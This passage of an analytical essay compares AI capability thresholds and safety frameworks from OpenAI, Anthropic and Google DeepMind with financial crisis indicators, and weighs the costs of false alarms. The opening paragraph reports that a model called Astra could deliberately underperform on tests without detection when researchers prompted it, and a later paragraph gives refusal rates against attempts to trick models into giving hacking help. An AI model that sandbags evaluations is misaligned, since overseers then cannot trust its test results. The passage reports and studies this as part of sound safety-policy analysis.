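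A model may also recognize that it is taking a test and behave differently. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without detection when researchers pushed it to. This makes a low score less reassuring, though it does not show that Astra hides its abilities without instructions. Financial data can mislead too, as Thailand's and South Korea's published reserves did before 1997. The remedy in both cases is evidence that does not depend on the suspect figure, such as a record of the central bank's commitments or of the model's behavior in ordinary use.

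Even an accurate score is a weak guide to how much harm will follow, because damage from hacking also depends on who has access to the model, how well its safeguards work, and whether defenders use it to repair flaws first. OpenAI tested how often its models refused when users tried to trick them into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra might therefore be harder to misuse even though it is more capable, although an attacker can keep trying.

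The link between test results and actual danger is also weak in biology. Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4 included questions about bioweapons and tasks in virology. A model that answers these correctly might still not enable a novice to do the laboratory work. Studies that compare people working with and without a model come closer to measuring the danger, but newer models may appear before the researchers finish.

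Economists could use credit growth as an indicator without fully understanding how credit booms cause crises, because they could check it against past crises. Without such a record, AI developers have to rely on an explanation of how an ability would lead to harm. Google DeepMind bases its critical levels on such explanations. The levels describe the minimum abilities needed for severe harm, so a model can have all of them without anyone using it to cause a disaster. An alarm at such a level should catch most dangerous models that fit the explanation, but it will often go off when no catastrophe follows.

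### Precaution and credibility

The best argument for raising the alarm early is that developers can recover from a delay but not always from a mistake. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on August 28 and released Astra 27 days after the first alarm. If someone steals a dangerous model, its developer cannot get every copy back. Safeguards also take time to build, so a developer without them needs more notice than one that has them ready. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

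The best argument against a low threshold is that a false alarm can make people less safe. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's acknowledgment that its limits on Astra would stop businesses and agencies from doing some legitimate work to fix weaknesses in their systems. If attackers have other tools, they can still exploit those weaknesses. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, also puts the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20 percent. OpenAI expects its safeguards to interrupt some tasks not directly related to cybersecurity.

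Competition also makes it harder to act on a threshold. In its current policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. It no longer promises to follow its strictest recommendations unless it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A threshold can therefore lose credibility even without false alarms, if it commits a company to a response that the company later decides it cannot carry out.

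These arguments conflict less if cheap and expensive precautions have different thresholds. Suppose that holding back a model costs 1 unit and would avert 100 units of damage if the danger is real. The developer should then hold it back if the risk exceeds 1/100, or 1 percent. If stricter monitoring costs 0.05 units and would avert 50 units of damage, its threshold is 0.05/50, or 0.1 percent. With the earlier risk estimate of 0.6 percent, the developer should introduce the monitoring and release the model. This calculation treats each precaution separately. If the developer has already chosen monitoring, holding back the model would avert less additional damage.

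The countercyclical buffer works similarly, starting small and growing with the credit gap. OpenAI's response in August was also partly gradual. It increased testing and monitoring and paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new requirements. In November it went further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

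Graduated responses make false alarms less disruptive, but they do not show whether the thresholds are well chosen. To judge that, developers need to record each alarm, the response and the results of later tests. Google DeepMind may change an alert threshold if a model reaches it but proves to be still far from the critical level. That is reasonable, but in finance Sarlin and von Schweinitz found that when analysts kept adjusting thresholds to new data, the changes mostly reflected noise. If the company published the old and new thresholds with its reasons, outsiders could judge whether new evidence justified the change or whether it only made the alarm less inconvenient.

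Anthropic's risk reports already provide part of such a record. The company plans to publish one every three to six months, and each must cover changes in its safeguards and important decisions since the last. The reports would be easier to score if Anthropic also stated, before each round of expert tests, how likely it thought the tests were to find a dangerous ability. Suppose a developer gave a 20 percent probability for each of 15 models, and so expected about three to have the ability. If experts found it in nine, the developer would have good reason to think its estimates were too low and that it should act on weaker evidence.
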